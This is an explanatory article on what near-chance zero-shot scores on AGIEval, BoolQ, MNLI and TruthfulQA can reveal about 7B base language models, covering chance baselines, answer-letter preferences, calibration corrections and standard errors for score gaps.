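# What near-chance zero-shot scores can show about differences between 7B pretrained language models

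## The four tests, how they are scored, and what chance means

Zero-shot accuracy is a standard measure for comparing pretrained language models. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually pretrain the model first, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) step by step until it predicts a very large body of text well, and then tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model has been pretrained but not tuned. A zero-shot prompt contains a test question with no solved examples, while a 5-shot prompt also includes five solved examples.

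Much research on pretraining compares two base models. A team trains both in the same way except for one choice, such as the mix of training text or the network design, gives them the same tests, and adopts the choice that scored higher. For models of about 7 billion parameters, scores on some popular tests are within a few points of the score expected from guessing, and the gap between the two models is often a point or two. What such a gap can show depends on how the scores were produced.

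### Why the comparisons use small models

Researchers compare data mixtures on small models and hope that the ranking carries over to big ones, mainly because big models are so expensive to train. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, cite up to 16,000 H100 chips for training Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, and 1,024 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. No laboratory will train the larger one twenty times to compare twenty data mixtures. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to assembling pretraining text, draws on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters trained on 150 to 450 billion tokens. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of the Llama 2 7B design on 210 billion tokens each. Models meant for release are trained on far more, such as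 the 36 trillion tokens that Zhang and colleagues list for Qwen3 1.7B.

7B is still a current model size. *Project Greenhouse* (October 2026) compares its own base models with others of up to about 7 billion parameters. It uses two recent 7B OLMo models as a reference because their pretraining text is public.

The strongest current models score far above chance on tests of this kind. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 95% of the SAT mathematics questions in one of the four tests. When two models both score around 90%, guessing contributes little to either score. How weak small models are also depends on how researchers train them. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), accuracy on the English part of AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, rises from 21.8% for a model with 71 million activated parameters (those used for any one token) to 37.4% for one with 3 billion,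 with the same training budget.

### Likelihood scoring

Pretraining teaches a network only to continue text, so a base model given an exam question may write the next exam question instead of an answer. Evaluators avoid this by taking the answer from the model's probabilities rather than from text it generates.

The evaluator first turns the question into a prompt that stops where the answer would begin. For each option, a program appends the option to that prompt and looks up the probability that the model gives to each of the option's tokens, t₁ to tₙ. The option's score is the sum of the logarithms:

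score(option) = log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the logarithms are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more likely option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions where that answer matches the key. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses this rule. The procedure uses no random sampling, so the same model with the same prompts gets the same score every time.

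The text the program appends depends on the format. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the program scores their letters. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options and the program scores the answer texts. The choice of format can change the result a good deal. Some evaluators don't use likelihoods. *No Second Run* (November 2026) still includes English AGIEval among its tests for base checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), but the prompt contains five solved examples and the model must write an answer that matches the key.

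BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, is the simplest example because each option is normally a single token. One question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the ice-hockey team reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost, so the right answer is "no". Suppose a model is given the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", and it assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes" and 0.24 to "no" (these numbers are invented). The logarithms are −1.20 and −1.43. "Yes" has the higher one, so it counts as the model's answer, and the item is scored as wrong.

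The remaining 0.46 of the probability lies on words that are neither "yes" nor "no", and the scoring ignores it. Probabilities of 0.0030 and 0.0024 would have given the same result, and so would 0.99 and 0.01, because accuracy depends only on which option is more probable. A model that made "yes" slightly more probable than "no" after every question, whatever the passage, would still get a respectable-looking score.

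### What the tests contain

Two reference points help interpret a score. The chance level is the expected accuracy of picking uniformly at random among the options, which is 1/k for a question with k options. The constant-answer baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent correct label, and it exceeds the chance level whenever the labels are unbalanced.

| Test | Questions | Options | Chance level | Constant-answer baseline |
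|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, English multiple choice | 2,546 | 4 or 5 | about 22.5% | probably close to chance |
| BoolQ, validation set | 3,270 | 2 | 50% | 62.2% ("yes") |
| MNLI, matched validation set | 9,815 | 3 | 33.3% | 35.4% ("entailment") |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 817 | varies | low twenties | none in the usual scoring |

**AGIEval** (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions with objectively right answers from official exams in English and Chinese, including the American SAT and LSAT, the Chinese college entrance exam and the Chinese civil-service exam. Its English multiple-choice part has 2,546 questions, which cover the three LSAT sections, SAT mathematics, SAT English (once with the reading passages and once without them), algebra word problems of the GRE and GMAT type, and translated civil-service logic puzzles. A typical SAT item gives (x − 1)/3 = k and k = 3,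 asks for x, and offers 2, 4, 9 and 10. The answer is 10.

Published chance levels for this test differ. Madaan and colleagues list 20%. *Complete-muE* (2026), on mixture-of-experts models, uses 25% for three of the subsets, two of them from the LSAT. But LSAT questions and the algebra problems have five options, while the SAT questions and logic puzzles have four. About 1,260 questions have five options and 1,280 have four, so the true chance level is near 22.5%. A score of 23.4% is 3.4 points above chance if chance is 20%, 1.6 points below if it is 25%, and about one point above if it is 22.5%.

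**BoolQ.** *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses real, anonymised Google searches that looked like yes/no questions. Annotators found a Wikipedia passage that settled each question and marked the answer. "Yes" is correct for 62.17% of the 3,270 validation items, so always answering "yes" gets that score. Human annotators reach about 90%. Clark and colleagues also tested several pretrained models of the time without training them on the task, and none beat always answering "yes".

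BoolQ scores are nonetheless usually compared with 50%. *Small LLMs* (2026), which compares pruned models with models trained from scratch, uses that figure and treats results near it as a sign that a model has essentially lost the capability. By that standard, a score of 58% would be evidence of some remaining skill, although always answering "yes" would score 62%. Other studies have left BoolQ out when evaluating small models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) drops it because every 150-million-parameter model in the study defaulted to the majority answer. *Programming Every Example* (2024), on cleaning pretraining data, omits it from one comparison because the scores fluctuated severely and tended to fall early in training.

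**MNLI.** The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2018) consists of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair labelled "entailment", the first sentence describes people starting to line up for a White House tour at the other end of Pennsylvania Avenue, and the second describes people forming a line at the end of Pennsylvania Avenue. Crowd workers wrote one sentence of each kind for every starting sentence, so the labels are nearly balanced. In the "matched" validation set, whose texts come from the same genres as the training set, 3,479 of the 9,815 pairs (35.4%) are labelled "entailment".

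Even large base models do poorly on this test. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), a 137-billion-parameter base model scored 43.7% with a few solved examples in its prompt, while a model trained on the task scored 92.2%.

**TruthfulQA.** This test has 817 questions to which many people would give a false answer. *TruthfulQA* (2021) presents it as a zero-shot test: no TruthfulQA question may appear as an example, although the standard prompt does contain unrelated trivia questions with answers. One item asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The right option is that they pass through the digestive system, and among the wrong ones is that watermelons grow in your stomach. MC1 is the variant with a single correct option per question. (What the test measures is a matter of dispute.)

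The number of options, k, differs between MC1 questions, so the chance level is the average of 1/k over all 817. A question with two options counts as 50% in that average, and one with ten counts as 10%. The average is in the low twenties. A constant-answer baseline does not apply when evaluators score the answer texts without showing letters. But the released data list the correct option first in every question, so if an evaluator lettered the options without shuffling them, a model that always answers "A" would get a perfect score.

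### Published scores near chance

Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, tested 24 models, including four base models with about 7 billion parameters, on eleven benchmarks with no solved examples in the prompt. The figures below date from 2024 and the models from 2023. The ranges come from three scoring methods that adjust differently for the length of the answer text.

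| 7B model | AGIEval English, by letter (%) | AGIEval English, by answer text (%) | BoolQ, by letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | 23.5 | 25.7–26.9 | 62.1 |
| Falcon | 22.3 | 25.2–27.2 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA | 22.0 | 25.8–27.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 | 24.4 | 26.4–29.1 | 63.2 |

When scored by answer letter, all four models come within two points of 22.5% on AGIEval, the expected score from random guessing. On BoolQ, three of the four score lower than they would by always answering "yes". A larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, scored 50.0% on the same AGIEval questions, also by letter. The scoring rule also matters. The four small models scored 74 to 78% on BoolQ when Wei and colleagues compared the plain probabilities of the answer texts.

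The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 23.44% on AGIEval, which they describe as around chance. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports MNLI results for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in several settings, and their lowest scores on the matched set are 31.5% and 32.0%, slightly below chance.

Pretraining papers each choose their own mix of tests, and these four rarely appear together for two 7B models trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues report a similar comparison between 1-billion-parameter models. They propose a way to train mixture-of-experts networks, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, on computers with slow connections between them. Their method includes merging similar sub-networks early in training, and they trained models with and without this step to test it. BoolQ accuracy was 53.85% without merging and 60.95%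 with it, and the average over eight tests rose from 48.99 to 50.95. They call the BoolQ improvement notable and conclude that merging "promotes faster knowledge establishment".

However, both BoolQ scores are below the 62.2% baseline that a model would get by always answering "yes". The 7.1-point rise on BoolQ accounts for 0.89 of the 1.96-point gain in the average score, so nearly half of that gain comes from a change below the baseline. The merged model may well be better, since it also gained more than three points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which both models were far above chance, but the BoolQ scores add little evidence for this. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.7% on BoolQ, half a point above the baseline, and two rival models of similar size scored 64.9% and 61.2%.

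TruthfulQA scores can be read the same way. In *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), a model with 0.7 billion parameters scores 23.1% on MC1 and one with 1.3 billion scores 21.2%, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper treats this as an example of a known pattern in which smaller models do better because they know fewer plausible falsehoods, but two models that were both guessing could just as easily produce these scores.

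Many comparisons use a single average. *Integral Transformer* (2025), which proposes a new network component, reports an unweighted mean over eight zero-shot tests. Earlier, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) ranked network designs by their mean accuracy on 31 datasets, where random guessing would average about 33%.

### Model A and model B

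In this invented example, a team tests two 7-billion-parameter base models, A and B, zero-shot. The models were trained the same way except for one choice. The last column gives each gap as a number of questions.

| Test | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Gap (points) | Gap in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval English | 23.4 | 24.4 | 1.0 | about 25 |
| BoolQ | 55.0 | 58.0 | 3.0 | about 98 |
| MNLI matched | 34.0 | 35.5 | 1.5 | about 147 |
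| TruthfulQA MC1 | 24.0 | 26.5 | 2.5 | about 20 |
| Average | 34.1 | 36.1 | 2.0 | |

B leads on every test, and its lead on the average is as large as the one Zhang and colleagues reported for merging. Many papers would credit such a lead to the training choice behind B. But B scores four points lower on BoolQ than it would by always answering "yes", and only a tenth of a point higher on MNLI than it would by always answering "entailment". If A had given those constant answers on both tests, its average would have been 36.3, ahead of B's.

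B is the better of these two networks if it would also win on new questions of the same kinds, and would win because it reads and reasons better. The team that trained them also wants to know whether the choice behind B would produce a better model again in a new training run or at a larger size. The table contains one training run of each network.

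## How guessing and answer preferences set a score near chance

### The guessing model

A language model that knows none of the answers still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The simplest account of this assumes that the model knows a share k of the questions and answers those correctly. On the rest it picks at random and is right with probability c, the chance level. So

accuracy = k + (1 − k)c = c + (1 − c)k

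On AGIEval, where c is about 22.5%, model B's score of 24.4% gives k = 1.9/77.5, or 2.5%, and model A's 23.4% gives 1.2%. As estimates of the share of questions each model can answer without guessing, these correspond to about 62 of the 2,546 questions for B and 30 for A. That twofold ratio depends on the value of c. With c = 20% the shares are 5.5% and 4.3%, and with c = 25% both are negative. The difference between the shares stays at about 1.3 points.

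The factor 1 − c shrinks differences in k. If k is 10 points higher for one model than for another, their scores differ by about 7.8 points on AGIEval, 6.7 on MNLI and only 5 on BoolQ. Solving the formula for k makes a small gap in scores look bigger. The BoolQ scores of 55.0% and 58.0% become 10% and 16% of questions known, a gap of six points instead of three.

That reading assumes that the model guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer, which language models rarely do. By the formula, a model that always answers "yes" knows 24% of BoolQ. The formula also cannot produce a score below c, yet such scores occur. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows models from the open Pythia family through their saved checkpoints on a two-option test. At three model sizes, accuracy falls below 50% for a stretch of training and then recovers. Random guessing would not cause this, so for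 a while these models must have systematically preferred the wrong option.

### Why a question near the floor carries little information

Item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the GRE, puts the same idea in a form that shows how much one question can reveal. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, and lets the probability of knowing the answer rise with θ along an S-shaped curve:

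F(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the test-taker has an even chance of knowing the answer, and a is how steeply the curve rises. The three-parameter model adds the guessing floor c, so that the probability of a right answer is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

A question is informative if a small change in ability θ changes the probability P of a correct answer a lot compared with the randomness of a single answer. Fisher information measures this as the squared slope of P divided by P(1 − P). The error in the estimate of θ shrinks as the total information from all the questions grows.

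Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, work out what the floor costs. Their subject is job tests where candidates may use an AI assistant, and where someone without the skill can still pass by pasting in the task, but the algebra is the same. The slope of P is (1 − c)aF(1 − F), and 1 − P equals (1 − c)(1 − F). Putting both into the definition gives

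information = (1 − c/P) × a²F(1 − F)

The first factor is the share of a question's information that remains after guessing, and the second is the information the question would provide if nobody could guess. Near the floor, both are close to zero, the first because P is barely above c and the second because F is close to zero. The table uses AGIEval's chance level of 22.5%.

| Probability of knowing the answer (F) | Probability of a right answer (P) | Share of information that survives guessing | Information compared with a question at F = 50% |
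|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.1% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 30.3% | 26% | 15% |
| 25% | 41.9% | 46% | 55% |
| 50% | 61.3% | 63% | 100% |

Models A and B are both near the top row. If all the questions were equally hard, measuring these models' ability as precisely as that of a test-taker in the bottom row would take about 125 times as many questions. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so most of the information AGIEval gives about a weak model comes from the test's easiest questions.

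If a model with a 1% probability of knowing each answer doubles its odds, its expected AGIEval score rises by less than a point. The same improvement in ability adds about 13 points if the model started at 50%. A one-point gap near chance could therefore reflect a large difference in ability or none.

Guessing removes more information from tests with fewer answer options. Peh and colleagues show that when a question's difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, the question keeps (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would provide without guessing, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. That share is a half for MNLI, which has three options, and a third for BoolQ, which has two, so BoolQ needs three times as many questions as a test without guessing to reach the same precision.

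*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that, for language models, the floor c may reflect answer preferences, prompt conventions or memorised text instead of lucky guessing. The paper fits item response models with and without c, using a procedure that stops asking questions once its estimate of ability is precise enough. On TruthfulQA, the version with c came closer to the language models' full-test accuracy, with an average error of 2.3 points compared with 4.9 without c under one stopping rule. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the version without c came closer but used more questions.

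### How the frequency of "yes" sets a BoolQ score

Consider a model that cannot tell from the passage whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and that says "yes" to a share q of the questions regardless. "Yes" is right for 62.2% of BoolQ's validation questions and "no" for 37.8%, so the expected score is

accuracy = 0.622q + 0.378(1 − q) ≈ 0.38 + 0.24q

This blind model can score anywhere from 38%, if it always answers "no", to 62%, if it always answers "yes". It scores 50%, the figure usually given as chance, when q is one half. It would match model A's 55.0% by answering "yes" 71% of the time, and model B's 58.0% by answering "yes" 83% of the time. If both models answered this way, B would give about 400 more "yes" answers than A. About 250 of those would turn wrong answers into right ones and about 150 would do the opposite, which would put B ahead by the 98 questions in the table with no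 difference in reading ability.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Zhang and colleagues reported that merging similar sub-networks raised BoolQ accuracy from 53.85% to 60.95%. Two blind models that answered "yes" 66% and 95% of the time would get those same scores. This doesn't prove that the merged model simply answered "yes" more often, but a table of predicted labels would show whether it did.

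*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI chose tests for developing its open 7B and 32B models. The team scored the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13B training run and ten outside base models that had used a similar amount of computation. It dropped BoolQ from the suite because models usually swung between predicting the majority class and the minority class. Checkpoints that close together in training can hardly differ much in how well they read, so the swings look like changes in answer preference.

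Always giving the more common answer scores 62% on BoolQ, and even the best model that Clark and colleagues trained on BoolQ's training set alone scored only 69.6%. The useful range of scores therefore starts at 62%, but most changes in an untuned 7B model's score happen below that.

On MNLI the labels are nearly balanced, so a preference for one answer affects the score less. "Entailment" is right for 35.4% of the matched pairs, and the other two labels for 32.3% each on average. If a blind model splits its remaining answers evenly between those two, it scores between about 32%, when it never says "entailment", and 35.4%, when it always does. But that range still covers almost all of the gap between the invented models. A blind model would get A's 34.0% by saying "entailment" a little over half the time, and B's 35.5% is only 0.1 points above the top of the range.

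### Preferred option letters

Many models favour some letters over others when answering multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2023) tested models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 school and professional subjects, chosen so that each letter was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of them, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%.

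Weak models can favor one answer letter much more strongly. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was nearly always right when the correct answer was A and nearly always wrong otherwise. The LLaMA models in the same study showed no significant effect of this kind. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, scored 26 small open models by the probability of the option letter. Seventeen answered "A" to most or all of the questions, although "A" was right for only about 5% of them, and two others mostly answered "D". When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, they found that 15 of those 19 were choosing by letter rather than by content. The base models in the group were even given eight solved examples, with each letter among the answers.

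Moving the right answer shows what a preference is worth in points. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, gave MMLU zero-shot to several models, first with the original order of options and then with every right answer placed at the same letter. These are the results for three base models of 6 or 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Original order (%) | Always A (%) | Always B (%) | Always C (%) | Always D (%) |
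|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| Yi 6B | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 63.1 |

Llama 2 7B's score varies by 43 points with the position of the right answer, from below chance to higher than either of the other models scored on the original test. Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the options on three subjects where they had checked that shuffling was harmless, and the model's score fell from 29.3% to 24.3%, just under chance. The subset has only a few hundred questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the original order may have accounted for the model's entire margin above chance.

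AGIEval uses the same kind of question, and the preference could affect its scores in two ways. The first depends on the answer key. If every letter is correct equally often, a blind model scores at chance whichever letters it prefers. But if one letter is correct for 26% of questions and another for 22%, a blind model that moves a quarter of its answers from the second letter to the first gains one point, which equals B's lead over A on this test.

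The other way is that a preference hides knowledge. Suppose a model gives its favourite letter on a share λ of the questions whatever they say, and follows the guessing model on the rest. With a balanced key,

accuracy = c + (1 − λ)(1 − c)k

A model with k = 10% would score 30.3% on AGIEval if λ is zero and 26.4% if λ is one half, so two models with equal knowledge can score almost four points apart.

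A and B may have different answer preferences even though they had nearly the same training. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA models of four sizes trained on the same text and found no consistent pattern in the letters the models favoured. They suspect that the preference results from an interaction between the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings. If so, any change to a training recipe may shift the preference, even if the change has no effect on ability.

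### Checks that expose a preference

The simplest check is to count how often the model predicts each label and compare the counts with the answer key. A BoolQ model that predicts "yes" 83% of the time, on a test where "yes" is right 62% of the time, has a preference for "yes". The comparison is needed because a perfect model would also predict "yes" more often than "no". Matching counts prove little, because a model that ignores the questions and predicts "yes" for a random 62% of them would match the key's totals but score about 53%.

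A confusion matrix, a table of correct labels against predicted labels, gives more information. It shows the recall for each label, which is the share of questions with that label that the model got right. Balanced accuracy is the average of these recalls. A blind model that answers "yes" to BoolQ questions with probability q has a recall of q for "yes" and 1 − q for "no", so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever q is. A blind model's balanced accuracy on MNLI is 33.3%.

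Model B's 58.0% on BoolQ could come from very different confusion matrices, such as the two invented examples below. The test has 2,033 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,237 with the answer "no".

| Possible version of model B | Right on "yes" questions | Right on "no" questions | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, says "yes" 83% of the time | 1,685 (83%) | 212 (17%) | 58.0% | 50.0% |
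| Some skill, says "yes" 57% of the time | 1,260 (62%) | 637 (51%) | 58.0% | 56.7% |

The version in the second row uses the passages to some extent, but plain accuracy does not distinguish it from the version in the first row. If A and B both ignored the passages, each would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and B's three-point lead would disappear.

Balanced accuracy doesn't reward a model for happening to prefer the more common label, but it also doesn't recover knowledge hidden by an answer preference. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the answer is "yes" and 0.6 when it is "no". Its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly, but it always answers "yes", so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A balanced accuracy near chance therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy is also usually noisier than plain accuracy because it gives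 more weight to each question with the rarer label, and a difference in balanced accuracy needs its own significance test.

For letters, the equivalent check is recall by letter. Zheng and colleagues measure preference by the standard deviation of these recalls rather than by how often the model picks each letter, because those counts also reflect any imbalance in the answer key.

### Corrections that try to remove it

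Corrections, unlike checks, change the model's answers. Most estimate the probability the model gives each label regardless of the question, then divide the label's probability on each question by that estimate.

Contextual calibration estimates a model's preference for each label from a prompt with no content. The evaluator keeps the template, replaces the question with a filler such as "N/A", and records the probabilities of the labels. In the ice-hockey question from BoolQ, the model gave "yes" 0.30 and "no" 0.24, and the right answer was "no". Suppose the filler prompt yields 0.35 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no" (again invented numbers). Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the second gives 0.86 for "yes" and 1.20 for "no", so the model's answer changes to "no", which is correct. Calibration can therefore raise the accuracy of a model like the one that always answered "yes" but gave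 it a lower probability when the right answer was "no".

The filler is the weak point of this correction, because a model's answer preference may be different after a passage and a real question than after "N/A". If the filler had given 0.28 and 0.25, the corrected answer would have stayed "yes". *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which estimates from content-free prompts made results worse.

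Zheng and colleagues instead estimate the model's preference for each answer letter from the test itself. They ask about 5% of the questions several times, rotating the options so that every option text appears once at each letter. This evens out the effect of the texts and leaves the model's preference for each letter. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the preference is about the same for every question and that it combines with the model's belief about the options by multiplication.

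Park and Lee tested corrections for letter preference on 41 open models, base and tuned, and 12 tests. These include TruthfulQA's MC1 questions with four options and LogiQA, the source of the civil-service puzzles in AGIEval. They measured how far a model's accuracy moves between the most and the least favourable letter for the right answer. On tests with at least three options, the average was 16.7 points. Dividing out the letter preference cut this to 9.6 points with Zheng and colleagues' estimate, and to 8.2 with the average probability of each letter as the estimate. As a control, they divided by the same estimates with the letters scrambled, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average. The proper correction raised it by 0.5, so the estimates do capture some real letter preference.

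So much remains because one average preference does not fit every question, as one of their examples shows. Phi-3 mini, a small tuned model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It answered "A" under all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three rotations, "heat" received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and option A received the rest. If the model's average preference were 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, dividing by those values would make "heat" win in the first two cases. In the third, where A is "light", the corrected values would be 1.7 for "light" and 1.6 for "heat", so the model would still be wrong.

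This limits how much a correction can help when comparing models. Ok and colleagues found that 15.4% of model pairs reversed their ranking on a test under some rotation of the options, both before correction and after either of the two corrections. Many of the pairs compared differ greatly in size, so two models a point apart would presumably swap places more often. Asking each question with its options in normal and reversed order, then multiplying the probabilities that each option text receives, reduced reversals to 10.6% of pairs and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But it also raised the share of questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points, so part of the gain in stability came from models repeating the same errors.

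Across all their results, the share of questions where the answer changed with the order of the options rose as accuracy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Order and letter therefore decide the most answers for the weakest models, whose scores are near chance.

Correcting for answer preferences with each label's average probability also has a drawback on BoolQ. It pushes an undecided model toward saying "yes" and "no" about equally often, which is reasonable for answer letters but not for a test where "yes" is right 62% of the time. A model that always said "yes" regardless of the question would drop from 62% to about 50%. The lower score reflects the model's ability better, but that ability hasn't changed, so a table that corrects only some models would be misleading.

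When a model is scored on answer texts instead of letters, as is usual for TruthfulQA, an answer can score higher because its wording is more common. The usual correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". The highest score then goes to the answer whose probability the question raises most.

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) checks whether this matters for a given test by scoring the answer options without showing the question. If that answer-only score is well above chance, the wording of the options gives the right one away. For the invented models, an evaluator could check whether B keeps its TruthfulQA lead with the questions removed.

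Dividing by the prior can also penalize real knowledge. Many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements, such as that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system. A model that has learned this fact may assign the sentence a high probability even without the question, and dividing by that probability reduces the credit for knowing it. An oddly worded option with a tiny prior, meanwhile, needs only a small absolute rise in probability to win.

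## Uncertainty from the number of questions

A model's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain, even if the model has no answer preference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both would give the same answers if asked again. This still doesn't show that the second model is reliably better, because a different 100 questions of the same kind would have produced different counts. For a model that is right half the time, the count typically varies by about 5 between sets of 100 questions.

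### The standard error of a score

The usual calculation treats the questions as random draws from a large pool of similar ones. On each draw the model is right with probability p. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and its square root is the standard error:

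SE(score) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For model A on AGIEval this is √(0.234 × 0.766/2,546), or 0.84 points. Halving it would take four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators drew many sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool. A's interval on AGIEval is 21.8 to 25.0, which includes the chance level of about 22.5. B's is 22.7 to 26.1, which just excludes it. These intervals compare each model with chance, not with the other model, so they are not evidence that B knows something and A knows nothing.

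On BoolQ the intervals are 53.3 to 56.7 for A and 56.3 to 59.7 for B. Both are below 62.2, the score for always answering "yes", so an unlucky set of questions does not explain why the two models score below it.

### The standard error of a gap

When two errors are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If two models have similar scores, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.4 times that of either score. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two models were equally accurate on the whole pool.

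| Test | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval English | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.3 to 3.3 | 0.40 |
| BoolQ | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 0.014 |
| MNLI matched | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 2.8 | 0.027 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | −1.7 to 6.7 | 0.24 |

The gaps on AGIEval and TruthfulQA are about the size of their standard errors, so question sampling could easily have produced them. The BoolQ and MNLI gaps pass a test at the 5% level. (The two BoolQ intervals for the separate scores overlap slightly, which shows that overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant gap.)

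But a preference for certain answers could alone produce both significant gaps, as the earlier calculations for blind models showed. A significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of questions, but it can't show why one model is more accurate.

BoolQ has enough questions to distinguish the two versions of model B described earlier, if the evaluator publishes the confusion matrix. The version with some reading skill has a balanced accuracy of 56.7% with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the blind version has 50.0% with a standard error of 0.7 points.

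### Comparing the models question by question

A and B answered the same questions, but the calculation so far treats them as if they had answered different ones. If some questions are easier for both models, some of the chance variation cancels in the difference between their scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores and analyse the paired differences between models. Miller also recommends using larger standard errors for questions that come in groups and calculating, before running a test, the smallest gap it could detect.

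A paired comparison starts from four counts. The counts below are invented, but they match A's and B's AGIEval scores:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 354 | 242 |
| **A wrong** | 267 | 1,683 |

Only the 509 questions that exactly one model got right, 20% of the test, affect the gap. Subtract A's result from B's on each question, and the difference is +1 on 267 questions, −1 on 242 and 0 on the rest. If d is the share of questions where the difference isn't zero, the variance of the difference is d − gap², so

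SE(paired gap) = √((d − gap²)/n)

With d = 20% the standard error on AGIEval falls from 1.2 points to about 0.9.

McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the models were equally accurate, each question that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. In 509 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 267 to 242 would happen about 29% of the time, so the one-point gap is still not significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, computes this probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 questions that only one model got right, and uses an approximation otherwise.

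The gain from pairing depends on how often the two models get the same questions right and wrong. After comparing more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang suggests as a rule of thumb that the paired error of a gap is about the same as the error of one model's score. On AGIEval that would be 0.84 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, reports paired errors from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

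*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models of about 7 billion parameters, two of them base models, on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores was 1.28 points when their answers were paired by question, compared with about 1.6 without pairing. An error of 1.28 points implies that, on about a quarter of the questions, one model in a pair was typically right and the other wrong.

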